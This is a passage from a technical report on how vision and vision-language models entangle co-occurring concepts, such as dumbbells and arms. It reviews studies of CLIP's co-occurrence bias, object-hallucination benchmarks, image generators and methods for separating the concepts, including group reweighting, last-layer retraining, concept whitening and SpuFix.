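The bias also appears when CLIP is asked about an object's parts. Yamada and colleagues gave it 356 images of three-dimensional scenes containing objects such as a person, a car or a cat, and asked what one of the objects "has". CLIP again tended to name something that belongs to the other object in the scene. This is closer to the case of arms and dumbbells, although an arm is part of the person, not the dumbbell.

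To compare models, Yamada and colleagues combine the two accuracies into one score:

CAB = (accuracy for the other object's colour − accuracy for the right colour + 1) / 2

A score of 1 means the model always outputs the wrong object's colour, and 0.5 means it outputs the right and wrong colours equally often. CLIP scored 0.96. Versions with other image encoders scored between 0.86 and 0.96, so encoder size made little difference. OFA, which was trained only to predict the next piece of its output, scored 0.11.

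CLIP and OFA differ in many other ways, so comparing parts of a single model is fairer. BLIP can match images with text as CLIP does, judge whether a given text fits an image, or write a caption. Its bias scores were 0.90 for matching, 0.86 for judging fit and 0.52 for captioning. The scores are lower for the last two, which process the image and text together. This suggests that part of the bias comes from reducing the image and text to separate lists of numbers before comparing them.

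### Accuracy on unusual pairs

Qu and Xie tested how much CLIP's accuracy depends on the company an object keeps in the training captions. They measured co-occurrence by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

Here p(a, b) is the probability that a caption contains both words, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities for each word. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as they would by chance. Qu and Xie calculated PMI for 21,718 words in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with captions.

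The PMI of two words can differ greatly from the PMI of the objects they name. If arms are visible in 80% of dumbbell photographs and in 17% of all photographs, their visual PMI is 1.5, using natural logarithms. Suppose captions mention an arm for 2% of dumbbell photographs and 0.1% of all photographs. The PMI of the words is then 3.0, although 98% of dumbbell captions omit the arm. If people never mentioned the arm with a dumbbell because it is obvious, the words would appear together less often than chance predicts. Qu and Xie acknowledge that they assume captions are a good proxy for what the images show.

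They generated 200,000 images, each combining an object from an ImageNet class with another object or feature, and had CLIP name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but with a gap of only 14 points, it must describe averages over many images. PMI is therefore a weak predictor of whether CLIP will get a particular image right.

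The image generator might also have drawn unusual pairs badly, so in a second experiment Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of each. There was still a 10-point gap between common and unusual pairs, and the correlation was 0.75. This is fairly direct evidence of reliance on co-occurrence, because the photographed object stays the same and only the pasted one changes. The pasted picture may hide part of the photographed object, but there is no obvious reason for this to happen more in unusual pairs than in common ones.

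Larger models did only slightly better. On the generated images, the gap fell from 14.8 points for the smallest CLIP model tested to 13.4 for the largest.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, conclude that CLIP learns to disentangle objects and recombine them. They tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data, and could accurately predict its performance from how often each individual object occurred in that data.

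Both findings can be true. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only combinations that had not occurred in training, so their study doesn't compare new combinations with familiar ones. It is good evidence that the concepts are not inseparable, since CLIP can handle two objects that never appeared together in training. But it doesn't rule out the smaller effect that Qu and Xie measured, a loss of accuracy when an object's usual companion is missing.

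*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in unedited photographs. It used a version of PMI to divide COCO photographs by whether an object appears with typical or unusual companions. CLIP scored 9.5 points lower on photographs with unusual companions. The gap was no smaller for OpenCLIP, at 11.0 points, even though it was trained on about two billion image-text pairs instead of CLIP's 400 million.

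The effect can also arise without captions. DINOv3 learns from images alone, and a linear probe on its activations showed a gap of 8.6 points. The two kinds of model were scored by different measures, so we can't tell from these figures which is worse.

Objects might simply be harder to recognize when they appear with things they rarely accompany. Gairola and colleagues checked this with generated scenes, where they could choose which objects appeared together. People named the main object correctly 98.3% of the time when it was alone and 97.3% when it was with objects that never accompany it in COCO. On the same test, the accuracy of a DINOv3 classifier fine-tuned on COCO's labels fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. People saw an early version of the scenes, but poor image quality is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

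### Reporting an object that is not there

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about pictures. It usually consists of an image encoder, often CLIP's, connected to a language model. Object hallucination occurs when such a model reports an object that the picture doesn't contain. In a typical case, the model reports a mouse next to a keyboard because the two usually appear together.

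The standard test has been POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It consists of yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs, such as "Is there a mouse in the image?" *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) describes three ways of selecting the absent objects. The random selection uses any absent object, the popular selection uses those that are frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial selection uses those that most often occur with the objects in the photograph. Each selection has 3,000 questions.

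If co-occurrence misleads a model, it should do worst on the adversarial questions, and most models tested in 2023 did. To check whether the answers matched what models say when describing an image, the study also had two models write captions, then asked them about the objects they had mentioned. One answered "yes" for all 664 objects, and the other for 961 of 1,034.

This effect has become small in newer models. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) gives results for five models, using two methods of choosing each word of the answer. Accuracy was at most 3.1 points lower on the adversarial questions than on the random ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about a point higher on the adversarial ones.

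Many of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked 137 POPE questions where a model had answered "yes" and the label was "no". The object was present in 25.5% of the photographs, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of the whole test, which noticeably changed the ranking of models. *SpecLook* (2026) tested a method that tries to answer from a single look at the image, and 234 of the answers it gave this way on POPE were marked wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were dropped as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

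POPE, however, covers only COCO's 80 classes, which do not include dumbbells, so a high score does not mean the problem is solved. Augustin and colleagues searched billions of web images for ones that make a model report an absent object. They did this for 380 kinds of object, including the 100 from Spurious ImageNet, one of which is the dumbbell. Some of the errors they found involve things that often appear together, such as sheet music leading a model to report a cello. Others, such as beads mistaken for a leopard, have no obvious link to co-occurrence.

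DASH-B is a harder test, built from images that had fooled two other models. On average, three open models correctly answered "no" to 96.0% of the POPE questions about absent objects, but to only 48.6% of those in DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini's figure on DASH-B was 76.7%. As with Spurious ImageNet, the way the images were chosen means that these figures don't measure how often models err in ordinary use.

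In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested co-occurrence more directly by editing real photographs. They chose pairs of objects that often appear together, erased one of them, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and asked models about the erased object. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered 64.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.0% for the newer Qwen3.5-27B and 29.3% for the older LLaVA-v1.6-7B.

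Many of the questions are deliberately misleading, though. One asks whether there are "wheels or chicken wings" under the skateboard, when there are neither. The models averaged 31.6% accuracy on such questions and 57.8% on direct ones. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) also shows how much a question's wording can matter. Two Qwen3-VL models scored about 89% on POPE but only 58% on questions with a false premise about easily confused objects. The low scores that Zhou and colleagues report therefore reflect both co-occurrence and leading questions.

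The direct questions are still much harder than POPE. Current open models often report a missing companion object, at least when someone has edited it out of a scene that strongly suggests it. Evidence on proprietary models is more limited. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 scored 63.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.4%, but the questions cover several images at once and do not isolate co-occurrence. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

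### The image encoder or the language model

A vision-language model may report a dumbbell in a picture of an athlete with empty hands. The image encoder may have given this picture almost the same list of numbers as a picture with a dumbbell. Or the encoder may have recorded the difference, and the language model may have reported a dumbbell anyway because athletes and dumbbells often appear together in text. In the second case, the error is not evidence of entanglement in the vision network.

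*HII-DPO* (2026) found that models of various sizes and designs still report objects that have been removed from pictures of their usual scenes. The paper attributes this mainly to the language model, but the rest of the scene is still visible, so the image encoder could equally be responsible.

Augustin and colleagues separated the effects of the language model and the image encoder by replacing one at a time. They compared three versions of LLaVA-NeXT with the same image encoder and training procedure but different language models, and two versions of another model, Prismatic, with the same language model but different image encoders. The table shows how often each version answered "yes" for images without the object and for images with it.

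| Part that differs | Version | False "yes" | True "yes" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Vicuna | 49% | 87% | 1.15 |
| Language model | Mistral | 31% | 83% | 1.45 |
| Language model | Llama | 26% | 81% | 1.52 |
| Image encoder | CLIP | 60% | 83% | 0.70 |
| Image encoder | SigLIP | 43% | 77% | 0.92 |

The versions with more false alarms also answered "yes" more often when the object was there, so some of them may just be readier to say "yes". The last column, calculated here from the other two, allows for this. It uses a standard measure from signal detection theory:

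d′ = z(true "yes" rate) − z(false "yes" rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling the two kinds of image apart. The differences shrink but don't disappear, so both the language model and the image encoder seem to matter. The two halves of the table use different sets of images, so they can't show which part matters more.

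Other results show that some of the problem arises before any language model is involved. CLIP's zero-shot predictions come only from its two encoders, and the DINOv3 probe uses no text, yet both did worse when objects appeared in unusual combinations.

Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA-1.5, a language model connected to CLIP's image encoder. On open-ended questions about photographs, its accuracy was about 15 points lower for the least related concepts than for the most related. They attribute this gap to the encoder, but the language model has also learned from text in which the words for related concepts occur together, so the gap could come from either or both.

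They also report that LLaVA answers "yes" more often when the words in a question commonly occur together, which they interpret as a bias that holds regardless of what the image shows. But they measured this only on questions whose correct answer is "yes", where answering "yes" more often also improves accuracy. To show that the bias comes from the words rather than the image, they would need to find the same increase on questions whose correct answer is "no".

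Two further tests could help locate the cause when a model reports a dumbbell that isn't there. One is to ask the same question with a blank image. If the model still answers "yes", the answer comes from language alone. The other is to train a probe on the encoder's output to tell empty-handed athletes from athletes with dumbbells. If the probe succeeds where the full model fails, the encoder's output contains the information needed to tell them apart, but the rest of the model isn't using it.

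### Generators and the missing companion

Image generators, which turn captions into pictures, can add things that the caption doesn't mention. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) counts any such addition as object hallucination and gives the example of a horse that consistently appears with a rider.

By this definition, an arm in a picture for the prompt "a dumbbell" is a hallucination. That seems too strict, because a short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified and the generator has to fill in the rest. If 80% of photographs of dumbbells show an arm, a generator that draws one 80% of the time is reproducing its training data accurately. It would go beyond the data if it drew an arm every time, and drawing one for "a dumbbell on an empty floor, with nobody in the picture" would be a clear failure.

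*MMDT* (2025) includes a controlled test for this. It requests one object from a pair that often occurs together in COCO and checks whether the generator adds the other. It also requests pairs that rarely occur together and checks whether both objects appear. Using both tests is useful because a generator that leaves objects out would do well on the first and badly on the second. The pairs come from COCO, so they don't include dumbbells or arms.

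Gairola and colleagues report how well Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large handled the second kind of request when they used it to make their test scenes. An automatic detector found 89.5% of the requested objects in the first picture generated for each scene, and 95.9% within three attempts. These figures combine typical and unusual scenes, but they suggest that the generator can usually draw the requested objects.

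Unrequested objects were a bigger problem. They appeared in early trials, so the researchers began asking for minimalist scenes and used two rounds of automatic checks to find any that remained. They kept 44.6% of the scenes and discarded the rest, some because of unrequested objects and some for other reasons, such as missing objects.

*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports the case closest to a held dumbbell. Given the prompt "a woman writing with a dart", an image generator drew her with a pen. The action of writing apparently led the model to draw the usual tool, much as a lifting pose might lead it to draw a dumbbell. The study also mapped which regions of a picture each word of the prompt influences. In a picture of a howling wolf, "howling" influenced both the mouth and the moon, which suggests that the word's representation includes both concepts.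 These are single examples, though, and such a map doesn't prove that the word caused the moon to appear.

There seems to be no controlled study of how image generators draw dumbbells. A simple one could generate several hundred pictures of "a dumbbell" and as many of a dumbbell on an empty floor, then count how many in each set show arms. The first result would need to be compared with the share of training photographs of dumbbells that show arms, and the second should be close to zero.

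## Ways to separate the concepts again

An image generator that can draw a dumbbell on an empty floor could help repair a classifier by supplying pictures missing from the classifier's training set. Researchers can also change the training procedure, the network's design, or the finished network. Repairs to a finished network usually take the fewest resources, but they can only use what the network has already learned.

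### Photographs that break up the pair

Suppose every training photograph shows both a dumbbell and an arm, or neither. Four simple rules then give the right answer for every photograph. The table shows which rules still fit after someone adds photographs of dumbbells without arms, arms without dumbbells, or both kinds.

| Rule for answering "dumbbell" | Original photographs | Bare dumbbells added | Arms alone added | Both kinds added |
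|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dumbbell is present | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| An arm is present | fits | fails | fails | fails |
| Either is present | fits | fits | fails | fails |
| Both are present | fits | fails | fits | fails |

Adding only bare dumbbells still allows a rule that counts any arm as a dumbbell, which causes false alarms. Adding only arms still allows a rule that counts a dumbbell only when somebody holds it, which causes misses. With the threshold of 1.5, the toy score 2d + 2a behaves like the first rule and 3 × d × a behaves like the second.

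The number of added photographs matters too. In Case 2, only 2.5% of the photographs showed one object without the other, and the network learned the difference between the objects 39 times more slowly than their sum. Raising that share to 25% lowers the correlation from 0.95 to 0.5, and the network then learns the difference only 3 times more slowly. A collection of 1,000 photographs with 25 exceptions would need about 300 more to reach that share, half showing each object alone. With the weight penalty used before (λ = 0.05), the arm's weight would fall from 0.24 to 0.03.

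Photos of bare dumbbells are easy to add to ImageNet because they have a correct label. Adding photos of empty-handed athletes would require a new class or a separate yes-or-no label for every object, because no existing class fits them.

New photographs can also introduce new misleading associations. If most photographs of dumbbells without arms come from catalogues with white backgrounds, the network can learn to treat a white background as evidence for "dumbbell". Editing leaves traces, which predict the label if only the dumbbell photographs are edited. Editing photographs of other classes in the same way would prevent this. Generated pictures need checking too. Gairola and colleagues discarded more than half of the scenes they generated for their 2026 test.

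Another approach is to edit the shortcut out of the training pictures automatically. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) does this with a component called an attention lens, which alters each picture before the classifier receives it. A classifier trained on ImageNet pictures with a watermark that revealed the class reached 52.4% accuracy on clean pictures without the lens and 61.0% with it. Training without watermarks gave 78.9%, so the lens recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the watermark. Using the lens in training without watermarks lowered accuracy to 76.1%, a drop about as large as the reported spread.

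For one artificial shortcut that covered about 2.5% of the picture, the method worked best when one of its settings roughly matched that share. An arm can cover much more of the picture than that, and more than the dumbbell does, so an automatic editor might remove the wrong object.

### Learning more from the exceptions

When counterexamples are rare, training can make better use of the few there are. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with 171 categories, including surroundings such as roads. Its training set has 2,180 photographs of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one.

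To find such pairs, they train an ordinary classifier and compute

bias(b, z) = (average probability of b when z is present) / (average probability of b when z is absent)

using only photographs that contain b. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the classifier relies on z to recognise b, although photographs with and without z can differ in other ways too. They selected the 20 pairs with the highest ratios and tried two repairs.

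Their first method uses class activation maps, which show how much each region of a photograph contributes to a class score. For photographs with both objects, it minimises

ordinary error + λ₁ × overlap of the two maps + λ₂ × drift from the original maps

The overlap term discourages the network from using the person's pixels as evidence for skis. The drift term stops the network from reducing the overlap by moving the maps away from both objects.

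The second method, feature splitting, divides the last layer's inputs into two halves, x_o and x_s, so that

score = w_o · x_o + w_s · x_s

For a photograph of skis without a person, the program replaces x_s with its recent average and learns only through w_o. It also gives these photographs more weight, which for skis is about nine times as much by the paper's formula. Both halves contribute as usual for all other photographs and after training.

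In an independent replication, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt both methods from the description. The table gives mean average precision, in percent, for the 20 objects with and without their usual companions.

| Method | Companion absent: original | Companion absent: replication | Companion present: original | Companion present: replication |
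|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Less map overlap | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Exceptions weighted tenfold | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Joint photographs removed | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |

Feature splitting improved recognition of objects on their own by about four points, with almost no loss in accuracy when they appeared with the objects they are usually paired with. Simple weighting did at least as well on objects alone but lost five points when the paired objects appeared together. Removing all photographs that show a pair together also helped with objects alone, but it discarded 29,332 of the 82,783 training photographs.

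The large gap between the two conditions overstates how much the networks rely on companions, because average precision also depends on how many photographs contain the object. For skis, the test with companions has 984 such photographs and the test without companions has nine. Both tests also include the same 39,511 photographs without skis. A classifier that recognised skis equally well with or without companions would still score lower on the second test. The original paper's largest improvement, 24.2 points for skis, was measured using just those nine photographs of skis.

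Both parts of feature splitting seem necessary. In the replication, splitting without the extra weight scored 23.6 on objects alone, and the extra weight without splitting scored 24.0, both close to ordinary training. The gains varied between datasets. On UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual settings, feature splitting raised the score from 43.0 to 49.9, although the test covers only skateboards, cars and buses. On a collection of animal attributes, the original paper reported a gain of 1.4 points without the usual companion, while Kim and colleagues found a drop of 0.3.

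Both methods need labels for the object and its companion, so using them on an ImageNet network would first require labels for arms. Reducing map overlap seems poorly suited to a held dumbbell, because the hand covers the handle. Singh and colleagues expect it to have trouble with overlapping pairs such as a person and a shirt. Feature splitting doesn't rely on where the objects are, but it needs at least some photographs of bare dumbbells.

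### Weighting whole groups

Giving extra weight only to photographs of bare dumbbells helps with misses more than false alarms. A more general approach is to sort the training photographs into four groups (dumbbell and arm, dumbbell only, arm only, neither) and give each group the same total weight. In Case 2, this reduces the effective correlation to zero without any new photographs.

The usual test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 3,498 and 1,057 pictures in the two groups with matching backgrounds, and 184 and 56 in the two with mismatched backgrounds. Giving each group the same total weight makes one picture from the smallest group count as much as about 62 from the largest.

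Sagawa and colleagues developed a stricter version called Group DRO. If E_g is the average error in group g, it aims to minimise

the largest of E_1, E_2, E_3 and E_4

In practice, Group DRO uses a softer version of its objective that emphasises the groups with the highest error. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, it had the best results on several tests of this kind in 2022.

The main difficulty is labelling, because someone has to record whether each training photograph shows an arm. Some methods avoid this by training one network, treating the photographs it gets wrong as the rare group, and giving those more weight when training a second. But the methods that Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed still need a separate set with many rare examples for tuning their settings. Weighting also can't add variety to the rare group. Once a network has memorised 56 pictures, it has almost no error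 left on them, so giving them more weight has little effect.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues propose a method that needs much less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way and keep every layer except the last. They then fit new last-layer weights on a small set of photographs that the network didn't see in training, with all groups equally common. Reusing the training photographs worked less well. For a large ImageNet network, refitting takes minutes on a single graphics processor, and they report that it significantly reduced reliance on backgrounds and textures.

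The method can work only if earlier layers already represent the bird separately enough from the background. To check this, researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them with the original backgrounds and with plain grey ones. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
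|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background classified birds on a grey background about as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had therefore learned to recognise the birds, even though it often classified pictures by the background when the bird and background didn't match. The class score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles the toy rule 2d + a, in which each object contributes independently.

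The last row should be interpreted with some caution. A network trained only on birds against grey can't have learned to use backgrounds, yet backgrounds reduced its accuracy to 75.2%, close to the 73.8% of the network trained on pictures in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. Errors can evidently come from unfamiliar clutter as well as from a learned link between birds and backgrounds. All these networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has many bird classes, so some of the bird features may predate the Waterbirds training.

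A second experiment avoids that problem because its networks were trained from scratch. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder image below, which was another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. The correct label depended on the lower image. When the upper digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Yet a probe on their activations could still identify the lower digits and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicles. When the upper digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, the probe came close to the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of lower image.

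This adds to the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks gave answers that didn't depend on the vehicle in similar pictures. A network can still represent a feature that doesn't affect its answers.

If retraining only the last layer separates two concepts, that is evidence that the activations feeding it already distinguished them, because new weights can't create a difference that the activations lack. It doesn't show that each concept has its own unit. Suppose one unit computes 2d + a and another computes a, where d stands for the dumbbell and a for the arm. The first unit mixes the two concepts, but weights of ½ on the first unit and −½ on the second recover d exactly. If the layer had only the first unit, no choice of weights could recover d.

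A failure would be harder to interpret, as with any probe. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and examined why it works. They conclude that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Testing this on dumbbells would take only a few hundred photographs of held dumbbells, bare dumbbells, empty-handed people and scenes with neither. If retraining only the last layer led the network to recognise bare dumbbells it hadn't seen before, and to stop mistaking athletes for dumbbells, the second-to-last layer must already have separated the two concepts to that extent.

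### Giving each concept its own axis

One can also build the separation into the network. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of the network's normalisation layers, which keep activations within a standard range, with a layer that computes

z = QᵀW(h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations and μ is its average. The matrix W rescales and mixes the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, a step called whitening. The matrix Q then rotates the result so that pictures of each concept score high on that concept's own axis. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting Q.

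The method needs example pictures of each concept, but the main training set doesn't need concept labels. Chen and colleagues used objects cropped from COCO as concepts for networks that classify scenes. They started with trained networks and needed one more pass through the training photographs. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points across the four network designs they tested, falling for two and rising slightly for the others.

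In a ResNet-18, the average cosine between pictures of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Part of the original similarity may have come from the test pictures, since cropped objects all differ from whole scenes in similar ways. Also training the ordinary network to classify the concepts left the cosine at about 0.74, so a layer can distinguish concepts without placing them at right angles.

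Whitening has an odd effect on concepts that really do belong together. Suppose a layer has one unit for dumbbells and one for arms, with standardised signals x_d and x_a whose correlation is r. Making the axes uncorrelated while keeping them as close as possible to the original concepts gives

dumbbell axis = p x_d − q x_a

p = ½ (1/√(1 − r) + 1/√(1 + r))

q = ½ (1/√(1 − r) − 1/√(1 + r))

At r = 0.7, p is 1.30 and q is 0.53. Raising the dumbbell signal by one step moves the picture 1.30 along the dumbbell axis, but raising both signals by one step moves it only 0.77. The axis now measures how much more dumbbell there is than one would expect given the arm, rather than the total amount of dumbbell. Later layers can undo the mixing, so no information is lost, but a person could easily misread the axis.

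How much this matters depends on the correlation across all the training photographs. The earlier estimates were 0.05 for arms in general, which would make q only 0.03, and about 0.7 for a hand gripping a bar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as airplane and sky. They suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes, which may correlate with one another but not with axes in other groups.

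Separate axes make it easier to measure how much the network relies on arms, though they don't stop it from doing so. Chen and colleagues shuffle the values on one axis among pictures and check how much the error grows. They found that the airplane axis mattered for recognising airfields but not bedrooms. A small increase in error for an arm axis wouldn't rule out reliance on arms, since other axes may also carry information about them.

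### Correcting a finished network

SpuFix, by Neuhaus and colleagues, changes only the class scores. It uses the components that they had already labelled as spurious in their search of ImageNet. If α_l(x) is the contribution of component l to the score for class k, the corrected score is

corrected f_k(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum runs over the spurious components of that class. To apply this to another network, they look for the direction in its last-layer contributions that varies most closely with α_l across the training photographs of the class. Nobody has to retrain the network or label anything new.

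The table shows the correction's effect on the Spurious ImageNet score. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the fraction of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that the correction closes.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Score before | Score after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
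| ResNet-101 | 82.8% → 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19% |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% → 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 | 10% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% → 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 | 6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% → 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 | 3% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 improved in 95 of the 100 classes, and its score for bookshop rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Neuhaus and colleagues found the components in this network, and the directions in other networks only approximate them, which probably explains much of the difference in gains between networks.

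The test is biased in favour of the repair, because the researchers used the same component values to choose the test photographs. They therefore also tried the repair on the 30 photographs they had collected without using a network. False alarms fell from 21 to 7 overall, and from 7 to 0 for flagpoles. This supports the method for the adversarially trained network, but they did not repeat the check on the other networks.

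SpuFix may correct less for a companion that is nearly always present, because it measures each contribution relative to the average training photograph of the class. In the toy rule 2d + a, suppose one component measures the arm's contribution exactly. If 80% of the dumbbell photographs show an arm, the average contribution is 0.8. SpuFix then subtracts only 0.2 when an arm is present, so an arm alone still scores 0.8, down from 1. For a companion in 15% of the photographs, such as a fully visible bird feeder, it would subtract 0.85.

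The correction also never raises a class score. It can stop the network from labelling an athlete a dumbbell, but it can help it recognize a bare dumbbell only by lowering the score of a competing class. In the toy example, the bare dumbbell keeps its score of 2, compared with 2.8 for a held one.

Other repairs change the activations inside a trained network, as Erogullari and colleagues did when they subtracted a timestamp's direction. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tested such a correction on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a second object can serve as shortcuts. The correction removed the background's influence more completely than the second object's. *Inference Dynamics* suggests this is because an object occupies fewer units than a background, and those units interact more strongly with the nearby car's features. An arm would probably be at least as hard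 to separate from the dumbbell it holds, since the two touch and partly cover each other.

### When one repair strengthens another tie

A network that can no longer use arms to recognize dumbbells may rely on the gym in the background instead. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that Li and colleagues found that reducing one shortcut increases dependence on others. Their 2023 paper compares this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up after each one is hit.

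An extension of Case 3 shows how this can happen even when training works perfectly. Suppose that the dumbbell is hard to see (v = 1), and that arms and gyms each have a correlation of 0.7 with dumbbells but no other connection to each other. The best weights are then:

| Available cues | Dumbbell | Arm | Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Dumbbell and gym | 0.34 | none | 0.46 |

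Without the arm, the weights of the dumbbell and the gym both grow by about a third, so the repair makes the network rely more on the gym as well as on the dumbbell. With a clearer view of the dumbbell (v = 0.1), the gym's weight would rise only from 0.106 to 0.115.

Results from *MiMu* (2025) suggest another way a partial repair could backfire. It trained models on pictures in which the background, a watermark or both could indicate the class. The watermark was a weak shortcut, and performance with several shortcuts often fell between the results for each alone. Removing only the watermark could therefore leave a model that relies more on the background and does worse when the background changes.

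This risk is greatest for repairs that retrain some of the weights. SpuFix leaves the other components' contributions unchanged, though they make up a larger share of what remains. After any repair aimed at arms, it would be sensible to also test the network on empty gyms and sports clothing.

### Unknown ties and useful context

All of these repairs need some information about what to separate. Automatic searches can help, but the bias ratio of Singh and colleagues covers only labelled categories, so it could not find arms in ImageNet. Its results also depend on the network used. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search, 18 of the 20 pairs matched on COCO-Stuff but only 10 on a collection of clothing photographs. The search behind SpuFix doesn't need a label for the companion, but it covers only the ten components per class that a person inspected.

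Even a known tie may be worth keeping. In Case 3, the error was 0.091 without the arm. With the arm it was 0.049 on photographs like those used in training, but 0.51 where arms and dumbbells appear independently. If they appear independently in a share p of the photographs in actual use, ignoring the arm is better when

0.091 < 0.049(1 − p) + 0.51p

This holds once p exceeds about 9%. A classifier for gym photographs might stay below that level, while one for a warehouse would be far above it.
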